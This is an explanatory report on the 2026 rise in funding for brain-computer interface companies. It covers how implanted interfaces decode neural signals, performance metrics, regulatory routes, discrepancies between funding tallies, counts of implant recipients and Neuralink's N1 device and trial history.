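# The 2026 surge of investment in brain-computer interface companies

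## How a brain-computer interface works and how its makers are funded

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records activity in the nervous system and turns it into commands for a machine, such as moving a cursor or typing a letter on a screen. Some devices also send signals into the nervous system. Developers of implanted BCIs mostly design them for people who still intend to move or speak but whose muscles no longer receive the brain's signals because of a spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement.

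The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that companies building BCIs had raised more than $1 billion that year, compared with about $1.56 billion over the previous four years combined. Fewer than 200 people worldwide had a BCI implant.

Research on brain-computer interfaces began long before the 2026 surge of investment. *Motor Cortex Coverage Predicts Signal Strength of a Stentrode Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface*, a study from 2025, dates the first long-term human implant to 1998. Many later results came from the Utah array, which Richard Normann invented at the University of Utah. The array is a grid of 100 silicon needles, 96 of them active, each 1.5 millimetres long, on a base 4 millimetres square. In 2004 and 2005, the first two participants in BrainGate, a series of clinical studies, each received one. They were men aged 25 and 55 who had been paralysed by spinal injuries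 years before. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, their brains still produced usable movement signals, which they used to open e-mail and control a television. The younger man reached between 73% and 95% of the targets on a screen, in 2.5 seconds on average. BrainGate scientists had co-founded a company, Cyberkinetics, to commercialise the technology, and the company sold the technology in 2008.

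### From a neuron to a cursor

One of the best-documented users is a man with ALS, known in research papers as T15, who joined the BrainGate2 trial in 2023 at age 45. Surgeons placed four Utah arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in turning his neural activity into cursor control.

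A neuron that fires produces a voltage spike lasting about a millisecond. The spike is very faint by the time it reaches an electrode. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017), an earlier BrainGate study, used detectors set to respond at 50 to 95 millionths of a volt, depending on the array. Electronics therefore amplify the signal before converting it to numbers. T15's system samples every electrode 30,000 times a second. Software keeps the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 hertz, where spikes show up, and subtracts the noise common to an array's electrodes.

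The software next reduces each electrode's signal to two features: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which gives a rough count of nearby spikes, and the average power of the filtered signal. It does not identify which neuron fired. This step reduces about 7.7 million voltage readings a second to 512 numbers, updated every 10 milliseconds.

A decoder then turns the 512 numbers into a movement. The decoder is software, usually a trained machine-learning model, though the one for T15's cursor was about as simple as such a model can be:

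v(t) = α · v(t−1) + (1 − α) · β · D · f(t)

Here f(t) is the list of 512 features and v(t) is the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. D is a table of weights for how much each feature should push the cursor in each direction. The number β sets the overall speed. The number α, which the researchers kept at around 0.9, sets how much of the previous velocity carries over, so that the cursor does not jitter. A higher α smooths the movement more but makes the cursor slower to turn. At 0.9, a reading loses half its influence after about 66 milliseconds.

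A second decoder estimates every 10 milliseconds whether the user is trying to click. It issues a click only when at least 80% of its estimates within 70 milliseconds indicate an attempt, and it then cannot issue another for one second.

In the last step, the user watches the cursor. If it drifts to the left, he corrects it, which produces new brain activity for the decoder to read. Any delay in this loop makes steering harder, so Pandarinath and colleagues used a monitor that redraws 120 times a second. Users do not necessarily feel that they are moving a limb. T15, whom the researchers had often asked to imagine moving a computer mouse with his right hand, described his method as "intuition".

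### Why the decoder needs training, and then more training

The weights in D suit only one person, because surgeons cannot choose which neurons a needle will land beside, and patches of cortex a short distance apart can respond to different things. When Singer-Clark and colleagues rebuilt T15's cursor decoder using one array at a time, the decoder using the best array pointed the cursor an average of 40 degrees off target, compared with 39 degrees using all four arrays. With another array, the average error was 88 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected by chance.

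To find the weights, researchers need to know what the user intends. Because they cannot observe this, they set up tasks in which they can safely assume it. A target lights up, the computer moves the cursor towards it, and the participant tries to make the same movement. Every two or three seconds, software fits a linear regression between the recorded features and the direction of the target. As the predictions improve, the computer gradually hands over control. The first time T15 used a cursor BCI, the handover began after 25 seconds and ended by about 34, and he hit his first target unaided at 40 seconds.

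So initial training can be very quick, but its results do not last. *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2026) lists the main reasons: the electrodes shift slightly in the tissue, neurons change how often and how strongly they fire, and scar-like cells gradually wrap the implant. As a result, the decoder's weights fit the signals less well over time. The standard remedy is to repeat the training exercise, often with a technician present, and the user cannot use the device for anything else during that time. One participant's signals in the 2017 study drifted so much that the researchers asked him to relax for 30 seconds before every block of tests so they could measure the baseline again.

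Better software has cut this burden. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed T15 for more than 19 months after surgery. He used his implant at home for over 3,800 hours in that time. He spent about 17 minutes a day calibrating the cursor with the linear decoder, and about 9 minutes after a neural network replaced it. With the neural network, he had control within the first minute of calibration. The system also retrained a separate speech decoder in the background while he talked, with an extra set of adjustable weights for each new day.

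*EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with a decoder that is first trained on pooled data from several users, so that a new user does not start from scratch, and then updates continually during use. It outperformed fixed decoders on data from three kinds of BCI task. Such updates still depend on knowing what the user meant. T15 provided some of this information by rating each decoded sentence, which produced correctly labelled examples.

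Throughout T15's long record, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes, but the decoder kept changing to keep up, so the record does not prove that the signal is free of drift. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) separates performance that researchers sustain by recalibration from performance that holds with a frozen decoder, and the latter is much harder to show. The difference matters to companies because a product that needs a technician's visit costs more to support with every patient added.

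### Where the sensor sits

The electrodes described so far sit inside the brain, but several companies place theirs elsewhere. The location affects the surgery, the signal quality and what the user can do with the signal. A single neuron's spike fades within a fraction of a millimetre, so only an electrode that pierces the cortex can pick it up. An electrode further away registers the summed activity of many neurons. The resolutions in the table come from *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* and, for the scalp, from *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact*, both published in 2026. The distances come from *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* (Chetty, Bennett and colleagues, 2026).

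| Position of the electrodes | Closeness or detail | How they get there | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cortex | 0.01–0.1 mm; under 1 millisecond | Surgery through the skull; electrodes pierce the brain | Scarring, drift, risk of infection |
| On the brain's surface, above or below its outer membrane | Around a millimetre; milliseconds | Surgery through the skull, sometimes only a small hole or slit | No single neurons; limited long-term data |
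| In a large vein above the motor cortex | About 6 mm from the cortex on average | Catheter through the jugular vein | Few suitable veins; heartbeat contaminates the signal |
| On the scalp | 14–20 mm from the cortex; detail of about 10 mm and 50 milliseconds | A cap, no surgery | Skull blurs the signal; blinks and jaw movements swamp it; daily set-up |

Recording from the scalp, or electroencephalography (EEG), carries virtually no risk of injury, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* (2025), so an implant has to offer enough extra to justify an operation. It is still fairly unclear how much more an electrode in a vein offers. Chetty and colleagues, some of whom work for Synchron, which makes the device, recorded from a vein and the scalp at the same time in a man with ALS. When he tried to move, the signal from a vein electrode changed more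 than the signal from a scalp electrode, but only in some frequency bands and conditions. Neither method could reliably distinguish attempts to move his left ankle from attempts to move his right. The researchers discarded stretches of recording with obvious interference, nearly all of it in the EEG, so the comparison probably makes EEG look somewhat better than it is. The comparison is also limited to one person and nine usable electrodes in the vein.

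An advantage of recording from farther away is that the summed activity of many neurons depends less on exactly where each electrode lies, and it may shift less from month to month. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of five people with the same vein device, found that the signals mostly held steady for up to a year. However, the task was modest. Participants produced a single command, equivalent to a mouse click, by trying to move their ankles or a hand, whereas T15 steers a cursor in two dimensions and also clicks.

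*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from August 2026, concludes that no electrode design yet balances signal quality, safety and durability. Investors are in effect backing different compromises among the three. At least one company, Merge Labs, hopes to avoid conventional implants by using ultrasound.

### Bits per second

To compare devices, researchers need a score that rewards speed and punishes mistakes. The usual one comes from a simple game. The screen shows a grid of squares, one lights up, and the user has to move the cursor there and select it. Pandarinath and colleagues give the formula, which in slightly different notation reads:

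bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t

N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, W the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. If the wrong selections outnumber the correct ones, the score is zero. The logarithm measures the information in one selection, which increases with the number of squares. The formula subtracts W because deleting a wrong letter on a keyboard takes another keystroke.

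Suppose a user faces 900 squares and in 60 seconds makes 50 correct selections and 2 wrong ones. The base-2 logarithm of 899 is about 9.81. Multiplying that by 48, the number of correct selections minus wrong ones, and dividing by 60 seconds gives about 7.9 bits per second.

The same 48 net selections on a grid of 36 squares would score only 4.1. Small squares are harder to hit, so the higher score on a finer grid is justified, but a figure in bits per second means little without the grid size. T15 averaged 1.67 bits per second on a grid of 36 and 2.90 on a grid of 196, after the researchers had also adjusted the cursor's speed settings. His score rose by nearly three quarters, but the formula implies that his pace went from one net selection every 3.1 seconds to one every 2.6.

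Card and colleagues also had T15 play the game with an eye tracker, a camera that follows the gaze and needs no surgery. The implant did much better on the fine grid, at 2.90 to the eye tracker's 0.80, but the eye tracker did better on the coarse grid, at 2.59 to 1.67. The implant's coarse-grid figure was measured before the tuning, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, an implant may add little speed for a person who can move their eyes and needs only large buttons.

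Company figures need a further check because the scoring can differ from the academic formula. Neuralink says on *Play Webgrid*, a public version of its own test, that trial participants have passed 10 bits per second. Its score also counts the number of click types, such as left and right click, which the academic formula leaves out. If each type multiplies the number of possible answers, having three types adds about 1.6 bits to every selection. The academic scores have their own bias, since Pandarinath and colleagues designed their sessions to measure peak performance rather than robustness. In 2017 they measured averages of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in their three participants, using decoders they had calibrated the same day.

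### Permission to test and permission to sell

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class determines which routes to market are open, according to FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. Before a company can sell a new implant, it usually has to test it in people, which requires an Investigational Device Exemption permitting the use of an unapproved device in a trial. FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) gives recommendations for laboratory tests and trials. A company normally begins with an early feasibility study, a small first trial meant mainly to show whether the device is safe and works at all. A larger pivotal trial comes later, and its results go into the application to sell the device.

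The conditions of an FDA exemption affect participants' daily lives. For the first nine months after T15's surgery, a researcher had to be present whenever he used his implant, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. After the exemption changed to let his carers connect the equipment themselves, his average rose to 9.5 hours.

High-risk devices ordinarily need premarket approval before they can be sold, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Two other routes require less evidence. For a 510(k) clearance, the company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This clearance can be narrow, and the one Precision Neuroscience won in 2025 covers implants of up to 30 days. For a Humanitarian Device Exemption, which applies to rare conditions, the company need only show probable benefit, not effectiveness. A headline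 about "FDA approval" of a BCI may refer to any of these, or only to permission to start a trial.

The European Union has no single equivalent of the FDA for devices. National authorities oversee trials. For a high-risk implant, the evidence is examined by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union. National health systems decide separately whether to pay for it.

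*Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in China's path to approval. Doctors first run investigator-initiated trials, typically with one to five participants. Registered clinical trials follow, and then a company may apply to the National Medical Products Administration. Moderate-risk devices generally fall into Class II and invasive ones into Class III, which carries stricter controls. A special procedure speeds up the review of devices that the regulator accepts as innovative. In June 2026 the agency defined a BCI as a device that reads signals from the brain or spinal cord, works mainly by decoding them in real time, interacts with the patient as it does so, and aims at a clinical improvement in an impaired function. The definition excludes wristbands that read only muscle signals and headsets for games.

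### Rounds, valuations and secondary sales

A company at the feasibility stage has little or nothing to sell, and trials cost a great deal, so it depends on investors' money. It raises that money in funding rounds, each a sale of new shares. The first substantial round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. Ideally, each round pays for the work that will persuade investors to join the next, such as a first human implant or the start of a pivotal trial. A round's name does not indicate how much it raises. For example, OpenAI led a $250 million seed round for Merge Labs in January 2026, according to Becher's *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI), Explained*.

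The price of the new shares implies a valuation for the whole company, which for Merge Labs was $850 million. Reports often leave out whether a valuation includes the cash just raised. If Merge Labs' figure does, the new investors own about 29% of the company, and if not, about 23%. A valuation applies the price that a few investors paid for some shares to every share, though nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that price. Investors in young companies also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything, so the other shares may be worth less.

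In a secondary sale, employees or early investors sell shares they already hold. The sale can produce a new, higher valuation, and it lets staff turn some of their shares into cash without waiting for a stock-market listing. The proceeds go to the sellers, so the sale gives the company no extra money for trials.

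## How much money has come in and how many people have implants

The Financial Times figures on funding and implants come from Michael Peel, Ian Bott and Clive Cookson (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried their article in Arabic, under a title that translates as "Investment flows to the 'mind-reading' chip". The article's funding figures are from PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. The $1 billion covers 2026 up to mid-September, and the $1.56 billion for the previous four years presumably covers 2022 to 2025. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded a decade ago, had raised the most, more than $1.3 billion over seven rounds.

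Michael Mager, who runs Precision Neuroscience, told reporters that investors were pouring into neurotechnology. A week later, his company announced a $250 million funding round.

The article does not name the companies behind PitchBook's totals, so the best check is a count that shows each round separately.

### Testing the totals

The *BCI Funding Index* (2026) from PL Neuro, a project of the technology company Protocol Labs, puts total funding at $4.32 billion for 31 companies. PitchBook's two figures, which cover a shorter period, add up to a little over $2.56 billion. PL Neuro's total also includes about $460 million from before 2022 and about $975 million that came in after the Financial Times article, which together explain most of the gap.

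PL Neuro dates every round, which allows totals for the same periods that PitchBook used. The sums that follow cover the 18 companies that raised the most, about $4.08 billion in total. The other 13 raised about $240 million combined, too little to change the results much.

The rounds from 2022 to 2025 total $1.80 billion, or $1.60 billion without the Chinese companies. The second figure is close to PitchBook's $1.56 billion, which suggests that PitchBook counted mostly Western companies in those years.

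The figures for 2026 fit less well. Up to mid-September, PL Neuro's list shows $844 million in new money, of which only $537 million went to companies outside China. Even if the 13 smaller companies had raised all their money in those months, and all of it outside China, the Western total would be under $800 million. Kovalev (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces in China*, cites a separate count of only $932 million for US start-ups from January to mid-November, a period that includes Precision's $250 million. To reach $1 billion by September, PitchBook probably included some Chinese rounds, or companies that PL Neuro leaves out, such as headset makers.

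But PitchBook cannot have included all the Chinese money. Peel and his co-authors report that venture investors in China put about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) into neurotechnology in the first half of 2026. Adding just the two largest American rounds from those months would bring the total to about $1.5 billion, which would be an odd amount to describe as "more than $1 billion". PitchBook's figures for 2026 and earlier years may therefore not cover the same mix of companies, and the comparison between them is rougher than it looks.

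A third estimate is closer to PL Neuro's. In *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders*, a June 2026 article for the trade publication BioWorld, Alexander put investment over the previous two years at an estimated $2 billion. PL Neuro's rounds for the same two years add up to $1.97 billion with the Chinese companies and $1.61 billion without them.

According to PL Neuro's figures, companies raised $119 million in 2022, $417 million in 2023, $223 million in 2024 and $1.04 billion in 2025. The surge therefore began in 2025, a year before the Financial Times reported it, but a single Neuralink round of $650 million made up most of that year's total. Neuralink has no round on the list for 2026. The other companies raised $1.82 billion that year by 17 November, more than four times their 2025 total and about as much as all 18 companies raised from 2022 to 2025. The number of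 rounds rose from 7 to 17.

### The large rounds of 2025 and 2026

The table lists every round of $50 million or more that PL Neuro includes in its total. PL Neuro converted the Chinese amounts from yuan.

| Date | Company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Echo Neurotech | about $50 million |
| 2 June 2025 | Neuralink | $650 million |
| 6 November 2025 | Synchron | $200 million |
| 15 January 2026 | Merge Labs | $252 million |
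| 5 March 2026 | Science Corporation | $230 million |
| 13 March 2026 | StairMed | $72.5 million |
| 29 April 2026 | Axoft | $55 million |
| 3 July 2026 | Gestala | $61.9 million |
| 24 September 2026 | Precision Neuroscience | $250 million |
| 28 October 2026 | NeuroXess | $105 million |
| 3 November 2026 | Nanochap | $75 million |
| 4 November 2026 | Active Technology | $69.5 million |
| 17 November 2026 | Science Corporation | $400 million |

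The last five rounds came after the Financial Times article and total $899.5 million. Two smaller rounds, $45 million for Coherence Neuro and $30 million for the Chinese company BCI-Sonics, bring the total to about $975 million. Companies raised nearly as much in those two months as PitchBook had counted for the first eight and a half months of the year. Science and Precision account for two thirds of the two-month total.

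The true figure is probably a little higher. Constantin (2026), in *'The pieces are finally in place'*, reported $13.5 million in October for Bridge Neurotech, which wants to read the brain with ultrasound, without an implant. StairMed, a Shanghai company, reportedly raised about another $210 million in the second half of 2026. PL Neuro excludes that from its total because it is unclear what the figure covers, and some of the money may have arrived before the article appeared.

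### Why the totals differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a BCI company. PL Neuro's list covers implants and "implant-adjacent" devices, so it leaves out BrainCo, a Chinese company that records from the scalp. By Kovalev's count, BrainCo has raised $370 million, which would put it fourth on the list. Chay (2026) uses a broader definition in *Neurotech in the US, wrapped up* and counts 2,727 neurotechnology companies worldwide, including some that have closed, been bought or work in neighbouring fields.

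PL Neuro's definition is also fairly broad. Science's first product is a retinal chip that sends signals into the nervous system but does not decode them. Merge Labs and Gestala are working with ultrasound. These three companies raised $966 million in 2026, more than half of the year's $1.82 billion. Investors therefore put much less than the headline totals into implants that let paralysed people move a cursor.

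Money raised before a funding round can also be counted twice. In April 2025 Science reported $104 million in convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, usually when the company next sells some. If Science then included those shares in the $230 million it announced in March 2026, adding the notes would double-count them. PL Neuro leaves the notes out for this reason and puts Science's total at $703 million. *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* (Dina, 2026) gives the company's own total as more than $900 million since 2021. Even if the notes were entirely new money, they would explain only about half of the difference.

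PL Neuro puts Precision's total funding at $405 million, while Precision reports $430 million. PL Neuro's figure omits $27.5 million that Precision raised in 2024 through a SAFE, an agreement under which an investor pays at once and receives shares in a later round. Including the SAFE would bring PL Neuro's total to $432.5 million, within $2.5 million of Precision's figure.

Companies may also include public money in their totals. Paradromics reports $180 million including federal funding, while PL Neuro counts $85 million for the company. Synchron's own total is $20 million above PL Neuro's. The gap was the same in early 2023, when Fast Company Middle East's *How VCs are vying for a piece of your brain* gave Synchron's total as $145 million and the rounds on PL Neuro's list came to $125 million. The extra $20 million therefore dates from early 2023 or before, and PL Neuro's notes suggest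 that it may be government support.

Funding totals are hardest to establish for the Chinese companies. Kovalev gives $387 million for StairMed, while PL Neuro gives $121 million, which would reach only $331 million even with the disputed $210 million. For Neuracle, which makes an implant that China approved in March 2026, PL Neuro counts $127 million across six rounds, while Kovalev lists the amount as not public.

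PL Neuro has a possible conflict of interest. The home page of its *Neuro Atlas*, the website that includes the index, discloses that Protocol Labs and a related firm, PL Capital, "hold, or may hold, financial interests" in companies featured there. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a newsletter produced in partnership with PL Neuro, lists "strategic investment" among the project's activities. Protocol Labs appears to have invested in Precision, which Clera's directory page *Protocol Labs* includes in the firm's portfolio.

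There is little sign that the index exaggerates the size of the field, though an investor might gain from doing so. PL Neuro's totals for Science, Precision, Synchron and Paradromics are all below the companies' own, and its $1.24 billion for Neuralink is below PitchBook's figure. Its entries for the two big autumn rounds match what the companies announced. Dina's article on Science confirms that company's $400 million round. *'The brain can recover'* (Dina, 2026) confirms Precision's $250 million round and $430 million total, citing the company's own press release.

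### Who counts as having an implant

The Financial Times count of fewer than 200 people needs similar care, because it seems to include people who had a device only briefly. The article's main example, whom the reporters describe as one of the fewer than 200, is Jason Knight, a 35-year-old American. Surgeons placed a device made by Precision while operating to remove tumours from his brain, and he used it to move a cursor and play computer games in a trial that lasted a few days.

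BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), an unsigned tracker, put the number of people with long-term implants in or on the cortex at about 100 in March 2026. It separately counted more than 100 others in whom surgeons had temporarily placed one of Precision's arrays during an operation. Together, the two groups total slightly over 200. If the Financial Times figure combines similar groups, about half of the people in it may have had a device only during surgery.

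Precision's research indicates how short these recordings are. In October 2026 the company published a preprint that combines data from 70 patients at twelve medical centres. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports more than 180 hours of data, an average of under three hours per patient. T15, by contrast, used his long-term implant at home for over 3,800 hours. The preprint also reports more than 100,000 "electrode deployments". Precision's array has up to 1,024 electrodes, so this is equivalent to about 100 placements of a full array.

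Brief recordings let a company test its electrodes in many brains without asking anyone to have surgery just for research. They cannot show whether a device lasts or whether people would want to use it every day.

University researchers have long done the same. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of 41 studies, describes the interface as an "opportunistic research experiment" when participants had epilepsy or a movement disorder. Paradromics began similarly, with an array that surgeons placed and removed during epilepsy surgery, according to the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports.

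Counting long-term users from the scientific literature is difficult because the same people appear in multiple studies. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* covers 112 studies published between 2000 and 2024, of which 71 had a single participant. BrainGate researchers produced 43 of the studies, though their trial had implanted devices in only 14 people by 2021. According to Particle.news' *New Global Registry Charts Brain-Computer Implant Trials and Highlights Security Risks*, the 112 studies represent 80 people.

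A tally by company or research group can only be partial, and the sources vary in quality. The BrainGate figure comes from a published safety study, *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*. For Neuralink, The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients* reports a number that Musk announced. The later figure is weaker because it comes from Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relies on a message on X.

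| Company or group | People | Date of count | Type of implant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 21, later 26 | January and June 2026 | Long-term | The Debrief; Basenor |
| BrainGate | 14 | 2004–2021 | Long-term, 872 days on average | *Interim Safety Profile* |
| Synchron | 10 | March 2026 | Long-term, in a vein | BCI Intel |
| Onward Medical | 5 | 2025 | Long-term | Neurotech Reports |
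| Precision Neuroscience | over 100 | March 2026 | Temporary | BCI Intel |

The long-term rows add up to 55, or 56 with T15, who joined BrainGate's trial after 2021. Most of the remaining 45 or so in BCI Intel's estimate are probably patients in China and participants in other university programmes, such as those at Pittsburgh and the California Institute of Technology. The number in China is especially uncertain. Kovalev explains that hospitals there can start a human study of an implant after their own review, and since May 2026 they have only had to notify the National Health Commission.

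The figure of nearly 200 is not directly comparable with earlier counts. Fast Company Middle East reported fewer than 40 people in early 2023, and Genetic Literacy Project's *100 people globally use brain-computer interfaces in clinical trials* (2025) gave about 100 in April 2025. Much of the apparent doubling since April 2025 probably comes from including temporary patients. Neuralink had only 26 participants by June 2026, two and a half years after its first, and no other company in the table has as many long-term users.

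All these counts leave out devices that doctors already use routinely. BCI Intel estimates that the total would exceed 200,000 if it included deep brain stimulators, which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and responsive neurostimulators, which treat epilepsy. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, would add still more. The usual reason for the exclusion is that these devices do not turn a person's intentions into commands. The exclusion is partly a convention, because a responsive neurostimulator records brain activity and reacts to it.

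Science's retinal chip does not read neural activity, so it also falls outside Peel and colleagues' definition of a BCI. People who have the chip are therefore probably missing from the count of fewer than 200, even though Science raised more money in 2026 than any other company on PL Neuro's list.

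## Neuralink: electrodes inside the brain

Neuralink has raised more money than any other BCI company and has the most long-term users. Its first product, Telepathy, lets a paralysed person move a cursor and click, roughly as BrainGate's system does for T15. Neuralink's main changes are to the hardware. Its electrodes sit on flexible threads instead of stiff needles, a robot inserts them, and the signals leave the head by radio instead of through a connector in the skin.

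Musk started the company in 2016 with eight scientists and engineers. Most of them had left by 2021, including Max Hodak, who later founded Science, and Benjamin Rapoport, who co-founded Precision.

### How the N1 implant works

*Neuralink*, a November 2025 profile of the company by Zou, Sehgal and Sundar, describes the N1 implant and the operation to insert it. Before surgery, the patient imagines moving a hand during an MRI scan, which shows the surgeon which patch of motor cortex to target. The surgeon then removes a disc of skull and opens the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. The surgeon outlines the target area on a screen, and the robot's software chooses insertion points that avoid visible blood vessels.

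Each thread is a strip of coated metal less than 0.005 millimetres thick, with a loop at its end. It is too thin and soft for a person to handle. The robot's needle hooks the loop, pushes the thread 3 to 5 millimetres into the brain, lets go and withdraws. The surgeon supervises and can step in. The implant, about as wide as a US quarter and 9 millimetres thick, then fills the hole in the skull, and the surgeon closes the skin over it.

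The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, four times as many as T15 has. Zou and colleagues describe 64 threads with 16 electrodes each, while the UK's Health Research Authority describes 128 threads in its summary of the British trial. If the total is still 1,024, each of the 128 threads would carry eight electrodes, so the two descriptions may refer to different versions of the device.

A chip inside the implant samples every electrode about 20,000 times a second and records each reading as a 10-bit number, producing roughly 200 million bits a second. Transmitting all of that would exceed the implant's limits on power and heat, so the chip detects spikes and uses Bluetooth to send only a summary of where and when they occurred. T15's equipment passes the full signal to outside computers, which extract the useful features. Neuralink's implant has to extract them inside the skull, and the company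 can change which features it extracts only by updating the implant's software.

Neuralink's app decodes the brain signals on a phone or computer. Participants train the decoder much as T15 did. Early in the trials, a good calibration took 40 to 45 minutes, and Neuralink aimed to cut that to under seven. As of August 2024, the delay between brain signal and cursor movement was about 22 milliseconds, mostly because of Bluetooth. The implant's battery recharges through the scalp.

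### The threads that came out

The first participant was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Arbaugh received his implant in Phoenix on 28 January 2024. Until then he had operated a tablet with a stick in his mouth. A carer had to put the stick in place, and he could use it only while sitting upright, which gave him spasms and pressure sores.

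The implant let him play chess and browse the internet while lying in bed. According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), he scored 4.6 bits per second in his first session, which the company called a world record, and later reached 8.0. In one week he used the device for 69 hours, 35 in research sessions and 34 for personal use. But a chart of his best daily scores shows that they rose to about 8, fell to about 2 and then slowly climbed back.

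The scores fell because threads had slipped out of the brain. Neuralink wrote that "a number of threads" had done so, and Zou and colleagues put the share at about 85% roughly a month after surgery. If the other 15% stayed fully in place, Arbaugh had about ten working threads left, with around 150 electrodes.

Neuralink responded mainly by changing its software to rely on the signal's average power instead of counting spikes. Average power also captures activity from neurons too faint to count one by one. The idea was not new, since T15's decoder uses both measures, but it suited an implant whose electrodes had moved away from their neurons.

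Neuralink changed the decoder and the user interface at the same time, and a better interface can raise a score without a better signal, so it is unclear how much the new measurement contributed to the recovery. Still, Arbaugh got back to his earlier peak with a small fraction of the electrodes in place. The number of electrodes does not seem to have been the main limit on moving a cursor, though speech or vision may need more. This weakens one argument for the company's plan to go from 1,024 channels to as many as 16,000.

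The company also changed the surgery. In an August 2024 update on its second participant, it reported that it had reduced the brain's movement during the operation and narrowed the gap between the implant and the brain's surface, and that no threads had retracted. Zou and colleagues explain that scar tissue takes a few months to anchor the threads. Neuralink's long-term monkey studies had found no movement after that, but Arbaugh's threads retracted before they were anchored.

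The FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for a human trial in 2022. Employees told Reuters, in a story that Virgin Radio Dubai carried, that the agency's concerns included the device's lithium battery, the chance that its wires would migrate and the difficulty of removing it safely. The FDA allowed a trial in May 2023.

A larger surgical change followed in June 2026, when Neuralink announced that, for the first time in its trials, it had inserted threads through the dura without cutting it open. Leaving the dura intact could reduce scarring and make the implant easier to upgrade or remove. But the membrane is opaque, which makes it harder for the robot to avoid the blood vessels beneath. One operation shows that the technique is possible, but not that it leads to fewer complications.

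### Participants, hours and scores

Neuralink has announced its participant numbers in occasional updates. The Debrief (2025) reported three participants, and *Elon Musk’s Brain Chip Firm Neuralink Says Its 12 Patients Have Used* (Zafar) reported 12. *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (Santhosh, 2026) gives the January 2026 figure of 21. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reports the latest figure, from the company's November announcement.

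| Date | Participants | Total use reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 | – | Neuralink |
| February 2025 | 3 | 4,900 hours | The Debrief |
| Late 2025 | 12 | 15,000 hours over 2,000 days | Zafar |
| January 2026 | 21 | – | Santhosh |
| June 2026 | 26 | – | Basenor |
| November 2026 | more than 30 | – | Silverman |

Hours of use are among the better evidence that people value the device. The late-2025 totals average 7.5 hours a day, though some of that was research time. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that use reached 17 hours a day. T15 averaged 9.5 hours a day once his carers could connect his equipment.

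Participants' scores have also risen. Tesla North reports that one participant passed 10 bits per second within a week of starting. It also reports a typing speed of 40 words a minute. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using an ordinary mouse.

Neuralink's scoring counts click types, which inflates its figures relative to academic ones. If the record came from a grid of 900 squares with three click types, each selection would count as about 11.4 bits instead of 9.8, and the academic formula would give about 9.7 bits per second. That is still more than three times T15's average of 2.90 on a coarser grid, but it compares Neuralink's best result with T15's average. Neuralink has said that a main aim of its expanding trials is to understand variations, presumably between participants, so a typical user probably scores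 well below the record.

Neuralink's training method may matter more than its record score. The company trained an encoder on 50,000 hours of brain recordings that weren't labelled with what the person was trying to do. The encoder condenses the signals before they are decoded. Training it this way teaches it the regular patterns in the recordings first, so it needs only a little labelled data afterwards. Neuralink says its decoders then kept working for weeks without recalibration. T15 still spent about 9 minutes a day calibrating his cursor. If the result holds across participants, it would remove much of the support cost that grows with every patient. Few rivals have enough recordings to try the same method.

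### What zero serious adverse events means

In January 2026 Neuralink said it had had no serious device-related adverse events. The best comparison is BrainGate's safety study, which recorded 68 device-related adverse events over 12,203 days of follow-up, as summarised in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026). Six of those events were serious, or about one every 2,030 days.

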